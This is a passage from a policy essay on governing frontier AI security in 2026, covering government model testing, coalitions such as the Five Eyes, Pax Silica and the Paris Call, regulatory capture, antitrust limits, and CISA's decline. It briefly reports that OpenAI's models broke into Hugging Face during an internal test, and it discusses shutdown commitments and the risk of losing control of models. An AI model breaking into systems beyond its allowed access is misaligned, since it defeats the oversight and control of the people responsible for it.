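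The evidence from 2026 does not strongly support the argument that compulsion would slow releases. Anthropic had Fable 5 back on the market after 18 days, and GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in limited preview under an arrangement that OpenAI called voluntary. Two cases with different models cannot settle the matter, but both reviews took much less than the order's 30 days. Uncertainty about how long a review will last may harm a developer more than the review itself, and a law could set a firm limit.

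The argument about candour is stronger. A law can oblige a company to hand over a model, but testers also need engineers who will explain odd results and suggest where to look for problems. A company that expects a ban may answer only the questions officials ask, or may avoid running tests whose results it would have to report. OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to help the people testing GPT-5.6, and they would probably have been less helpful during a dispute with the government.

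However, the June controls had already weakened this advantage, because they gave developers a reason to be guarded even in a voluntary review. Anthropic responded by supporting a power to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the statement. The Center for American Progress similarly wants any power to restrict a model to be temporary and open to challenge in court.

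The best compromise would require access to any model above a published threshold, whether or not the company plans to sell it or release its weights, and a written decision within a fixed time. This is close to the mandatory testing that Microsoft called for in December. Sharing anything else, including early warnings and unfinished results, could stay voluntary, and that information could be kept from officials who can punish companies.

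Until a law requires testing, a coalition can encourage developers to accept it by offering benefits in return that they cannot buy elsewhere. The government could reserve its secure computing sites, help from its hackers and its intelligence on foreign spies for companies that submit their models for testing. A large developer worried about theft might well accept. A company that plans to release its weights publicly has much less use for help guarding them, so the offer would be weakest for open-weight releases, which cannot be reversed.

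## Building coalitions across borders

A government can bargain only with developers it can reach, and most countries have no leading developer. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) cites Stanford figures for 2024 in which the United States produced 40 notable AI models, China 15 and Europe three. The United States and China also had about 89% of the measured computing power in large AI clusters. A minister in Norway can tell hospitals how to use a foreign model, but has little say over how its developer tests or secures it.

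Countries with leading developers need foreign partners too. Open-weight models and flaws in common software libraries cross borders easily. If a gang tries a new attack on a Portuguese port on Monday and an American one on Thursday, a purely American coalition will probably not learn of the attack until Thursday.

### Small group, open declaration or universal agreement

A minilateral coalition is a small group of selected countries. The main alternatives are a voluntary declaration that many can sign and an agreement meant for every country.

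| | Small group of allies | Open declaration | Universal agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Enough to share secrets | Enough to share general findings | Low, so rivals want proof of compliance |
| Speed | Fast if the partners already work together | Fast if the text asks for little | Usually years |
| Coverage | Few countries, perhaps with vital companies or supplies | Whoever chooses to sign | Nearly everyone, if the major powers join |
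| Legitimacy | Weak among outsiders | Depends on who signs | Strongest, because every state had a say |

Universal agreements are hard to reach. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, warns that UN negotiators, who work by consensus, may settle for the weakest terms that every country will accept. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) notes that the United States and the Soviet Union took eighteen years to reach their first nuclear arms control agreement.

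Zelikow and colleagues propose using groups of several sizes at once. In the smallest, the United States, Britain and a few chosen allies would work with frontier companies to learn what hostile states or criminals could do with the most advanced models, and how people might lose control of one. Their staff might have to build models designed to do harm to find defences, much as vaccine researchers work with live pathogens, and few governments would want to spread that knowledge widely.

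A larger group would include the countries that supply AI hardware. Outside China, the main ones are the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel. Zelikow and colleagues discuss, but do not endorse, a bargain in which leading producers share the benefits of safe AI with countries that agree to control risky uses at home. The producers could enforce it by restricting exports of key hardware. The largest group would exchange scientific findings, and China would be welcome to join.

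This is a better plan than using one group size for all information, because each kind is shared only as widely as is safe. But Zelikow and colleagues, writing in December 2024, also wanted the inner group to keep its distance from regulators so that companies would trust it with their secrets. Eighteen months later, the US government, which would lead that group, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so a company might now doubt that this distance would last.

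### The Five Eyes statement

On 22 June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned business leaders that frontier AI would "fundamentally" change attack and defence within months. The five countries make up the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that grew mainly out of the Second World War. As Muncaster (2026), in *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*, reported, the agencies recommended five steps:

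- Disconnect systems that do not need outside connections.
- Install patches faster.
- Deal with old systems that no longer get support.
- Limit who can reach sensitive systems, and check their identity properly.
- Rehearse for a breach, on the assumption that one will happen.

Most security teams already knew this. The statement was useful mainly because five governments with access to secret intelligence agreed on how urgent the problem was. That agreement may persuade a board that has put off replacing old equipment. The statement offered companies no money and placed no duty on them. A port in Portugal, which is outside the alliance, could follow all five steps, but it would not see the evidence behind the warning or get any private alerts the allies send each other.

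The agencies also urged organisations to use AI in their own defence. US export controls on Anthropic's two withdrawn models were still in force that day, so four of the five governments were recommending AI defences while the United States kept some of the strongest from those four countries' citizens. An alliance can share intelligence well without agreeing on access to models.

Zelikow and colleagues warn against automatically making the Five Eyes the core of an AI coalition. Its membership reflects a history of intercepting messages, and it leaves out most of the countries that make AI hardware. They think a new group could still copy its methods for vetting people and protecting secrets across borders.

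### Pax Silica

The members of Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, want to secure the supply chain that runs from minerals and energy through chips to data centres, and to rely less on suppliers that could cut them off. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration, and India joined in early 2026. The declaration is a political statement, not a treaty, so it does not legally bind its members.

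Chatham House describes the grouping as a "coalition of capabilities", in which countries trade economic benefits without needing to share democratic values. Some scholars, including Anton Leicht, think this exchange could eventually hold members together better than common values would. That is plausible as long as every member has something the others need. A country whose contribution becomes replaceable would have much less protection than in an alliance based on principle.

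Private companies own most of the factories and data centres, so member governments can deliver only by changing what companies do. They can subsidise a plant, promise to buy its output, speed up permits or block an export. There is little public evidence of results. Chatham House, writing only three months after the launch, identified no new supply that the grouping had produced, which is unsurprising since a chip factory takes years to build. A government thinking of joining should ask for a list of projects, with an owner, budget and date for each, and find out which projects companies would have built anyway.

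Even a successful Pax Silica would cover only part of AI security. Reliable supplies make members harder to blackmail, and trusted factories make chips harder to tamper with. Neither stops a thief from copying a model's weights, so members would still need another arrangement to prevent such theft.

### The Paris Call

States and companies jointly signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, after a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

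Other official copies differ. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only six governments, omitting Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but adds a tenth company, Sakana AI. According to the Canadian page, the statement is open to new endorsements and still being updated, which probably explains most of the mismatch. The Dutch copy and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also include "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian copy does not. A coalition should keep one dated master copy, because a signatory could otherwise dispute what it had agreed to.

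Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed Macron's Paris Call, but their home government did not, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The US absence matters because the signatories promised strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, and that promise adds little where a country's authorities have set few binding standards.

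| Subject | What the signatories promised | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Who decides when it is appropriate |
| Shutdown | Developers will be able to stop models they control, including during training and internal use | What should trigger a shutdown |
| Test results | Signatories will publish findings that are not sensitive, in a standard format | When, and who decides what is sensitive |
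| Incidents | Signatories will work on sharing reports and early warnings | How quickly, and whether to create a joint mechanism |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer confidential channels | By what date |

The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak, and the right-hand column supports this, since the signatories set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The sixteen companies that made commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024 went further in one respect, by promising not to publish models that passed thresholds they themselves considered intolerable.

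The shutdown promise is the most useful part of the text. It covers internal use, which matters because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. A developer could make the promise checkable by naming the events that would lead it to stop a model and reporting how long a practice shutdown took.

In a September declaration that companies did not have to sign, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of AI before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, check compliance and bring states together when AI passed agreed thresholds. The 21 countries did not include the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India.

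Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway backed both texts. In seven weeks they gained the signatures of France, Britain, Japan and several important developers, while "mandatory" testing became testing "where appropriate". Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies insisted on the change, but declarations are usually weakened to gain more signatories. Britain's signature suggests that the Paris Call still has some substance. Britain had refused to sign the 2025 Paris summit declaration, partly because it offered too little practical clarity about global governance, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*.

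### Making companies in other countries comply

A declaration with no means of enforcement can gain one if its members control something companies want. Snower and Twomey (2026), in *Coalition-Based Digital Governance in the Era of AI*, call coalitions a second-best solution, the best available when global coordination is out of reach and national rules are too weak. Their coalition would have common standards that work across borders and shared systems for controlling data. Its members would coordinate enforcement through trade-based compliance, soft-power monitoring and hard-power sanctions.

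Trade-based compliance could mean letting developers sell their models in member countries only if they meet the coalition's security standard. Suppose a developer earns a profit of $50 million a year in each of ten countries, and meeting the standard would cost it $300 million a year. If one country demands compliance, the developer will leave, giving up $50 million to save $300 million. If seven countries demand it together, the developer would lose $350 million by leaving, so it does better to comply. But if two of the seven later grant it an exemption, it would lose only $250 million, so it will leave the other five.

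Coalition members need a rule against private exemptions as much as a good standard. García-Herrero and Dutta argue that a single dependent country has negligible market power, but that a coalition's could be decisive.

Monitoring is less burdensome for members, who could publish comparable results for each developer and let customers and insurers react. It works best on companies that care about their reputation, so it would have little effect on a developer that has already decided to ignore the coalition. Sanctions could affect that developer, but a country whose hospitals run on the developer's models would hurt itself by imposing them, and the developer's home government might retaliate. Snower and Twomey are probably right to combine the three approaches, though a new coalition should start with monitoring, since members can hardly justify a trade restriction without evidence that a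 company has broken the standard.

Trade rules can also fail to influence a developer that gives away its model's weights, because it may have no sales in the member countries to lose.

### Options for states without a leading developer

In a paper published by the Portulans Institute in Washington on 30 June 2026, García-Herrero and Dutta treat the withdrawal of Anthropic's models as a warning to every dependent country. They write that the US Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes' notice, and that the European Union's extensive AI rules could not keep the models available in Europe. They call this the N−2 problem because, in a world of N states, only two can hope to control the whole chain of AI production.

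García-Herrero and Dutta compared seven economies on eleven layers of the AI supply chain and seven kinds of governing power. The European Union led on five of the seven powers but rated poorly on nine of the eleven layers. Taiwan had world-leading chip factories but minimal governing power. They conclude that such economies should specialise and pool their strengths, as European countries did when they built different parts of Airbus aircraft, though they admit that Airbus was unusually successful.

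Their central proposal is shared computing power, which they compare to a spare wheel. Members would keep buying foreign models and chips but would have enough capacity of their own to run essential services if a supplier cut them off. European countries already do a version of this through EuroHPC, jointly buying supercomputers in Finland, Italy and Germany and agreeing on who may use them. A planned set of much larger AI centres was still at an early stage at the start of 2026.

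The capacity a shared backup centre needs depends on how many member countries lose access to their AI models at the same time. Suppose six countries each have 15 essential services that depend on American models. If the supplier cut off one country at a time, a centre able to run 15 services would protect all six. In June 2026 every foreign customer lost access at once, and the centre would have needed to run all 90 services. Members have to either pay for that much capacity or agree beforehand whose services come first. They also need a model that no foreign government can withdraw, such as an open-weight model they have already downloaded and tested.

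A member that develops enough capacity of its own can stop sharing it and still benefit from the coalition's bargaining power. The silent firms in the ten-firm example face the same temptation to free-ride. García-Herrero and Dutta leave this problem largely unsolved, though they suggest measuring every member's contribution and agreeing on rules before building anything. Joint ownership would also help, because a departing country could not take the machines with it.

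*Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026), an article from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, puts more weight on supplies that others cannot easily replace. Liu argues that complete self-reliance is unachievable and that countries should instead build small, trusted groups around complementary industries, so that each depends on the others about equally. One example is light-based technology for advanced AI chips, in which French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies specialise in different components.

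Such leverage weakens when a country uses it. Liu describes how Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers. A coalition that relies on a vital component for leverage should probably keep that leverage as a deterrent and not use it in minor disputes. Liu's proposal is still a research programme, so it does not specify which partners a government should choose.

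### The costs of leaving countries out

If China sees groups like Pax Silica as an attempt to cut it off, it has more reason to hoard minerals and less reason to share warnings. But the rivalry predates these groups. China tightened its export controls on rare earths in April and October 2025, before Pax Silica existed. Inviting China to join would not have secured a strong agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights, and that the United States has no incentive to restrain its own companies by treaty.

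Leaving China out of secret work therefore does less harm than it first appears, but leaving it out of emergency warnings could do a great deal. If a member discovers that criminals are misusing a Chinese model, it needs to know whom to call at the developer and in the Chinese government. Zelikow and colleagues propose keeping separate groups for defence and for common safety problems. Similarly, countries that plan their nuclear defence together also sit with China in the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

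Dependence on one supplier state is a stronger objection, particularly to a group that the United States leads. The June controls applied to allies and rivals alike. Before joining, a government should ask for a written promise of advance notice of any cut-off, with longer notice for hospitals and other essential services. An American president could break such a promise in an emergency, so the government would still need a backup.

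Small groups could also block wider agreement if powerful states settled matters among themselves and lost interest in anything larger, or if rival groups adopted standards that were hard to merge. The evidence is mixed. The governments that backed both the September call and the Paris Call evidently saw no conflict between the two. The United States fits the objection better, since it belongs to the Five Eyes and leads Pax Silica but signed neither text. But it has also left the World Health Organization and climate agreements, so small AI groups can hardly be the main reason it did not sign. Britain's plan to broker a global AI agreement during its coming G20 presidency will be a useful test, because the United States and China both belong to the G20.

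### Preparing rules for use after a crisis

Small groups may make wider agreement easier if they draft rules that other countries can adopt after a disaster changes their minds. Wilkinson and colleagues expect rapid progress on global AI governance only once the consequences of doing nothing become too serious to ignore. They think governments should have "off-the-shelf" agreements ready for such a crisis.

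Under the plan, states would settle the scope, main duties and key terms of an agreement in advance. The rest would come in separate parts, so governments could use the section on biological weapons, for example, without waiting for agreement on financial markets. Existing institutions would enforce the agreement where possible, because building new ones takes time. States would also agree on "red lines", levels of risk that would trigger particular responses, and set up direct channels between leaders, like the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington.

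The best precedent for having a small group draft an international AI agreement is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down HFCs, a group of industrial chemicals. A US-led draft had existed for years, so negotiators could move relatively quickly once the politics allowed a deal. But countries adopted the amendment under the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that every UN member had already joined. A small group can write a good draft, but it still needs a larger forum with the authority to adopt it, and AI has no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol.

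A crisis does not guarantee cooperation either. Wilkinson and colleagues compared three crises. Governments responded well to the 2008 financial crisis because all the major powers suffered, the problem was clear, and capable institutions already had enough authority to act. After the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks, technical experts in different countries could work together outside normal diplomacy. COVID-19 produced much less lasting cooperation because governments disputed its origin, politicians attacked the experts, and countries competed for vaccines.

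An AI disaster could easily resemble COVID-19. If an AI agent damaged one country's power grid, its developer might be in a rival country and hold the evidence in its private records, and other countries might be unharmed. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that Wilkinson and colleagues are right to emphasize preparing trusted experts and ways of sharing evidence so heavily. A draft treaty would be of little use while governments still disagreed about what had happened.

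The Paris Call's signatories could begin with the incident reports they have promised to work on. They could write a short draft that defines a serious incident, lists the records a developer must preserve, and names a technical team that countries on both sides of a dispute would trust to examine those records. The signatories should show the draft to American and Chinese experts before a crisis, when a request for changes is less likely to look like an attempt to escape blame.

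## Keeping a coalition accountable and able to survive losing a partner

A coalition that has prepared well for a crisis can still fail before one arrives. Its strongest members may shape public policy to suit themselves, or the people most at risk may have no say in what it does. A partner may also leave, taking money, legal protection or technology that the others cannot quickly replace. Coalitions in the United States faced all of these problems, or at least accusations of them, in 2025 and 2026.

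### How companies capture policy

Regulatory capture means that firms bend public rules or regulators towards their own interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that this need not involve corruption. An official who hears mostly from AI developers may honestly come to see problems as they do. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially exposed to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. A coalition can add to the danger by giving those firms regular private meetings with officials.

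Capture can start with agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials work on. If developers choose a coalition's topics, the coalition might spend years on foreign theft of models and never discuss accidents in the developers' own tests. Officials may also depend on industry expertise. An agency that cannot test a model has to accept the developer's description.

Industry can also gain influence through staff who move between companies and agencies. An official who hopes for a job in industry may go easy on future employers, and a recruit from industry may bring its assumptions. Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, chief information security officer of the data-analysis company Palantir, to lead CISA, as McKay (2026) reported in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* Industry is an obvious place to look for someone who has defended large networks,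 so the nomination is not evidence of capture. But a nominee like this should stay out of decisions about the former employer and wait before returning to it.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how the industry influences AI policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting and 13 named advocacy, such as lobbying legislators. Ten named academic capture, in which companies steer research or promote particular researchers, and nine information management. Seven mentioned officials' deference to high-status people, and seven mentioned influence over the media. These counts show which channels worry experts most, but not how often companies use each one or how often it works.

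Another study, AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate, and violations or disputed readings of laws on matters such as privacy and copyright. This definition of capture is broad, since a company that breaks copyright law has not necessarily captured the people who write it, and the argument that regulation slows innovation is sometimes correct. The total also depends on what journalists chose to report. Neither study measured how much weaker the rules became.

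Replacing a coalition with a regulator would not remove the risk of capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that other groups with a lot to lose from AI, including lawyers, universities and media companies, could try to capture a central AI regulator.

### The order that Trump shelved

The first attempt at what became Executive Order 14409 is the best recent test case for these ideas. According to Fortune (2026), agencies spent weeks negotiating the text, and leading AI companies knew what was in it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the White House sent a draft to private-sector representatives on 19 May, two days before the planned signing. Trump then called off the signing with hours to go.

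Semafor's sources said Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had persuaded the White House to drop the order. They found allies at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Musk publicly denied pressing for the delay, according to PYMNTS. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the country's lead over China.

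Trump signed the order 12 days later. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the shelved draft and the signed order nearly identical, and both ruled out mandatory licensing. The main change reduced the government's early access from 90 days to 30. Lennett quotes the 90-day period from the shelved draft, so the cut probably came after the calls, although the draft leaked on 22 May suggested that it came earlier.

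Some of this looks like regulatory capture. A few rich men with private access seem to have stopped a text that several agencies had negotiated. The revised version was less demanding for developers, including companies that two of the men ran. The public learned about the calls from unnamed sources.

It could also have been ordinary consultation. Governments should listen to companies before asking them to delay products, and the industry was divided, with OpenAI and Anthropic supporting the order. Trump may not have needed much persuading. A source told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that he "just hates regulation" (Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026)). The clearinghouse, the classified test and early access all remained. A 30-day review may be better policy than a 90-day one, because defenders get the model sooner.

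The evidence shows influence more clearly than capture. If Trump had signed the first draft, a critic could have called that capture too, since two of the largest developers supported it and could handle a long review more easily than a small rival could. Judging the procedure is more useful than judging the outcome. Officials should give everyone affected the same draft at the same time, record who asks for which change, and explain the changes they make. In the May episode, officials did badly at recording requests and explaining changes.

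A coalition can apply the same rules to itself. It could publish a log of its meetings with officials about rules, along with any text it proposed, and keep only details of threats secret. The log would let outsiders compare what the coalition requested with what the government did, though it could not stop a billionaire from calling the president. Wei and colleagues also recommend independent funding and more technical expertise in government and civil society, which would give officials sources of advice outside industry.

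### People who bear the risk without a seat

James Lewis, a cyber policy researcher, told McKay about local water utilities with 12 employees, where "one guy does cybersecurity in his spare time". Local governments are often also short of security staff. In a 2024 survey, 80% of respondents had fewer than five dedicated security employees, according to StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026). States cannot easily fill the gap. Their technology and security chiefs say they need more money, staff and training to protect water, energy and healthcare, according to Jones's *State authorities warn they lack resources to address cyber threat* (2026).

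These organisations, the volunteers who maintain open-source software and the people who drink the water rarely help decide what a coalition does. A coalition run by large companies could therefore choose tools that need a security team, or send volunteers more reports than they can read, without anyone involved in the decision objecting.

In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that serves many local governments, announced a pilot with OpenAI. State, local, tribal and territorial governments will use OpenAI's technology to find and confirm security flaws, decide which matter most and help fix them. The center wants to learn whether AI can help small teams make better decisions and respond faster.

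The pilot is worth running, because a small team has more to gain than a bank from a tool that does some of the work. But small teams were probably shorter of staff time than of ways to find flaws. Tyler Scarlotta, who manages the centre's programmes for members, said that a city or county may have one technology employee with little time to formalise security practices. A longer list of flaws could make that employee's job harder. The pilot should record the hours the tool saves or adds and the number of flaws people fix, as well as the number the tool finds.

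Help from a supplier does not give local governments a say in how the project is run. OpenAI can change the price, product or terms after the pilot, and it has an interest in a favourable result. Participants should be able to take their data and records elsewhere, and someone outside both organisations should evaluate the results. The governments should also help choose which problems the tool is used for.

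Critics of open membership argue, fairly, that some secrets are safe only in a small group and that a small town's only technician has no time for monthly meetings. A coalition can largely solve these problems by paying for a shared representative. An association of small utilities might appoint an engineer who votes in the coalition, draws a salary from it, and reports back to the association. That engineer should have access to sensitive plans and the power to delay any that assume resources small operators do not have.

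Reaching weak operators takes work even when help is free. The Water Watch Center opened in August 2026, after cyberattacks linked to Iran. By late November, utilities in 26 states had signed up, according to *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026). More than 100 water systems had contacted the center. That is a decent start for three months, but the United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, so the center had heard from about one in 500.

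### When cooperation becomes collusion

Companies that cooperate in private can also harm their customers. Antitrust law generally lets competitors share facts about a threat and then decide separately what to do. It is much stricter about joint decisions on prices, supply, or whom to deal with.

Suppose a new security measure costs each of three cloud companies $4 per customer. If they set prices separately, one might absorb the cost to win business while the others add $4. If they all agree to add $6, each makes an extra $2 per customer, and customers cannot avoid the charge by switching among them. Agreeing on the price is collusion, even if the security measure is excellent.

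| What members agree to do | Likely position under US law |
|---|---|
| Warn each other about an attack | Usually lawful |
| Publish a security standard that any company can meet | Usually lawful |
| Refuse to deal with suppliers that fail the standard | Risky, because it could be a boycott |
| Delay their next models until a shared safety test is ready | Risky, because it limits what customers can buy |
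| Charge customers the same extra fee for security | Collusion |

An agreement to delay releasing models is the hardest case for AI security. A delay could prevent serious harm, but it could also protect the companies' older products from competition. Members should get antitrust advice before they discuss a delay, and they can ask the Justice Department for its view in advance. Having a legislature or regulator require the delay would be safer, because it can hear from customers and smaller rivals first.

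Coalitions that mainly do joint research can use the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. If a qualifying venture notifies the government, anyone who later wins an antitrust case over its notified activities can generally recover only their actual losses, rather than triple that amount. Federal Register (2026) lists June notices under this law from several consortia, including the Bytecode Alliance Foundation, which develops open-source software. The law does not excuse price-fixing, and it would be a poor basis for an agreement to hold back products.

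### Losing the government

For many coalitions, the government is the hardest partner to replace. CISA lost a third of its staff through several decisions. McKay describes layoffs, resignations, and a request that Congress cut $495 million from the agency's budget. Congress reduced the cut to around $300 million. In late August 2026, CISA ended six types of free security assessment for infrastructure operators. It called them redundant, but a utility with no security staff may have had no other assessment.

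The agency has since started to rebuild. About 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances in September, and Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had promised to refill about 600 posts, according to Smalley (2026) in *CISA head says agency must change quickly*. In October CISA set a year-long schedule for reviewing its services, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*. Yet Trump's proposed budget for 2027 would give CISA $386 million less than in 2025, a cut of about 13%, so a coalition should not plan on getting the old level of help back.

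Local governments also lost a shared service in 2025, when CISA ended its cooperative agreement with the Center for Internet Security, which runs the Multi-State ISAC for state and local governments. CISA replaced the agreement with grants, free tools and direct assistance. Grants let each government buy what it needs, but a town with one technician may struggle to apply for them, and separate grants do not replace a body that notices the same attack in 30 towns. StateScoop links the center's pilot with OpenAI to this change, which leaves states and towns more responsible for their own defence.

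The end of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) shows how quickly a coalition can lose its legal basis. The Department of Homeland Security created the council in 2006 and renewed its charter in September 2024, according to DHS's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2024). Six months later, Secretary Kristi Noem abolished it. Her order also ended the department's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, according to JD Supra's *CISA reevaluating its critical infrastructure public-private partnership*.

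CIPAC's private meetings depended on an exemption from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires public notice, open meetings and balanced membership. Congress had authorised the Department of Homeland Security to create exempt committees, but never wrote CIPAC itself into law. A former CISA official explains this in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, and adds that many people wrongly believed the exemption shielded records from freedom-of-information requests.

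The oil and natural gas industry stopped giving the government the findings of its cyber working group until the department restored legal protection, according to FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026). The industry kept its working group, so its members could still learn from each other, but the government could no longer learn from their findings or pass them on to other sectors.

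On 1 July 2026, after a gap of almost 16 months, the department established a replacement called ANCHOR-CI. It has councils for individual sectors, for industries that span several sectors, for regions, and for problems that affect many sectors, such as AI threats. Its meetings are closed, but CISA must post the agendas, according to AFCEA, a defence and technology association. The department also wants member organisations of different sizes and rural representation, which partly answers the complaint about exclusion.

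Sources disagree about how much legal protection ANCHOR-CI restored. FDD says that it preserves CIPAC's protections, but Smart Cities Dive and HIPAA Journal report that it lacks CIPAC's liability protection. The sources may be referring to different protections, because the exemption from open-meeting rules did return. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the health sector's ISAC, and Jennifer Lyn Walker of the water sector's ISAC both consider the gap serious. A company should therefore not treat an invitation to a council as antitrust clearance.

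ANCHOR-CI may also be easier to disrupt than its predecessor. Sectors used to choose their own representatives, but CISA's director can now approve, appoint and remove members. This power could speed things up in an emergency and bring in companies that an established group had kept out, but it also lets one official remove a critic. FDD sensibly asks CISA to publish its eligibility rules and explain its choices. Since the department set up ANCHOR-CI by notice, for a renewable two-year term, a later secretary could end it much as Noem ended CIPAC.

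### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can lose a supplier too. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts.

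Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) draws on the court's opinion to describe what happened next. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. On 6 March the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days, by 2 September.

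The Pentagon had used two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the rulings conflict. In August a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring its use in work done for the department.

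On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the request because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

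The Pentagon and Anthropic each have a reasonable concern. A military cannot easily rely on a tool whose maker might decide during an operation that a lawful task is unacceptable. A company should also be free to refuse uses it considers dangerous, and losing the contract is a more proportionate consequence than being excluded from other firms' Pentagon work. A more practical remedy for the fear that Anthropic would secretly alter Claude would be a contract that freezes the version in use, requires notice of every change and lets an independent engineer check it. Those terms would not settle which uses are acceptable, so the parties needed to agree on that before the Pentagon came to depend on the model.

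While the dispute continued, Anthropic still discussed Mythos Preview with other government officials and kept its testing agreement with CAISI. Having separate agreements with separate agencies probably helped, because ending one did not end the others. A coalition can copy this by keeping emergency contacts and flaw reporting out of its commercial contracts, and by requiring members to continue both for a fixed period after any dispute.

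### Which safeguards would have helped

| Safeguard | What it does | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A basis in statute | Stops one official from abolishing the body | Budgets and staff can still shrink |
| Several funders | Keeps staff paid when one leaves | Funders may all cut back together |
| More than one supplier | Keeps work going after a dispute | Both suppliers may rely on the same cloud company |
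| Public reporting | Lets outsiders notice capture or decline | Members can choose flattering figures |
| Seats for outsiders | Brings in people who bear the risk | A seat without a vote, pay or information changes little |
| Binding rules in reserve | Keep basic duties alive if cooperation fails | The agency enforcing them may be weak too |

A statute is worth having, but it offers limited protection. CIPAC had no statute of its own, so a secretary could abolish it. CISA does have one, and it still lost a third of its staff. The information-sharing law of 2015 has lapsed because Congress gave it an expiry date. A better law would create the body, protect its members' discussions and fund it for several years, without requiring a vote every few months to renew it.

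Having several funders is the most practical way to protect a small coalition from losing one. If an agency that pays 70% of a $2 million budget leaves, the remaining $600,000 may not cover the analysts. If no funder pays more than 25%, at least $1.5 million remains after one leaves. Having several funders also makes the coalition harder to capture, since no single funder can threaten to close it.

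A second supplier costs money even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose an agency would lose $20 million if its only AI supplier left suddenly, and keeping another one ready would cost $2 million a year and prevent the whole loss. The second supplier is worth paying for if the chance of a sudden departure is above 10% a year. After the events of 2026, a chance that high is not an absurd estimate for a government that depends on one developer. But staff have to practise switching, or much of the $20 million loss will happen anyway.

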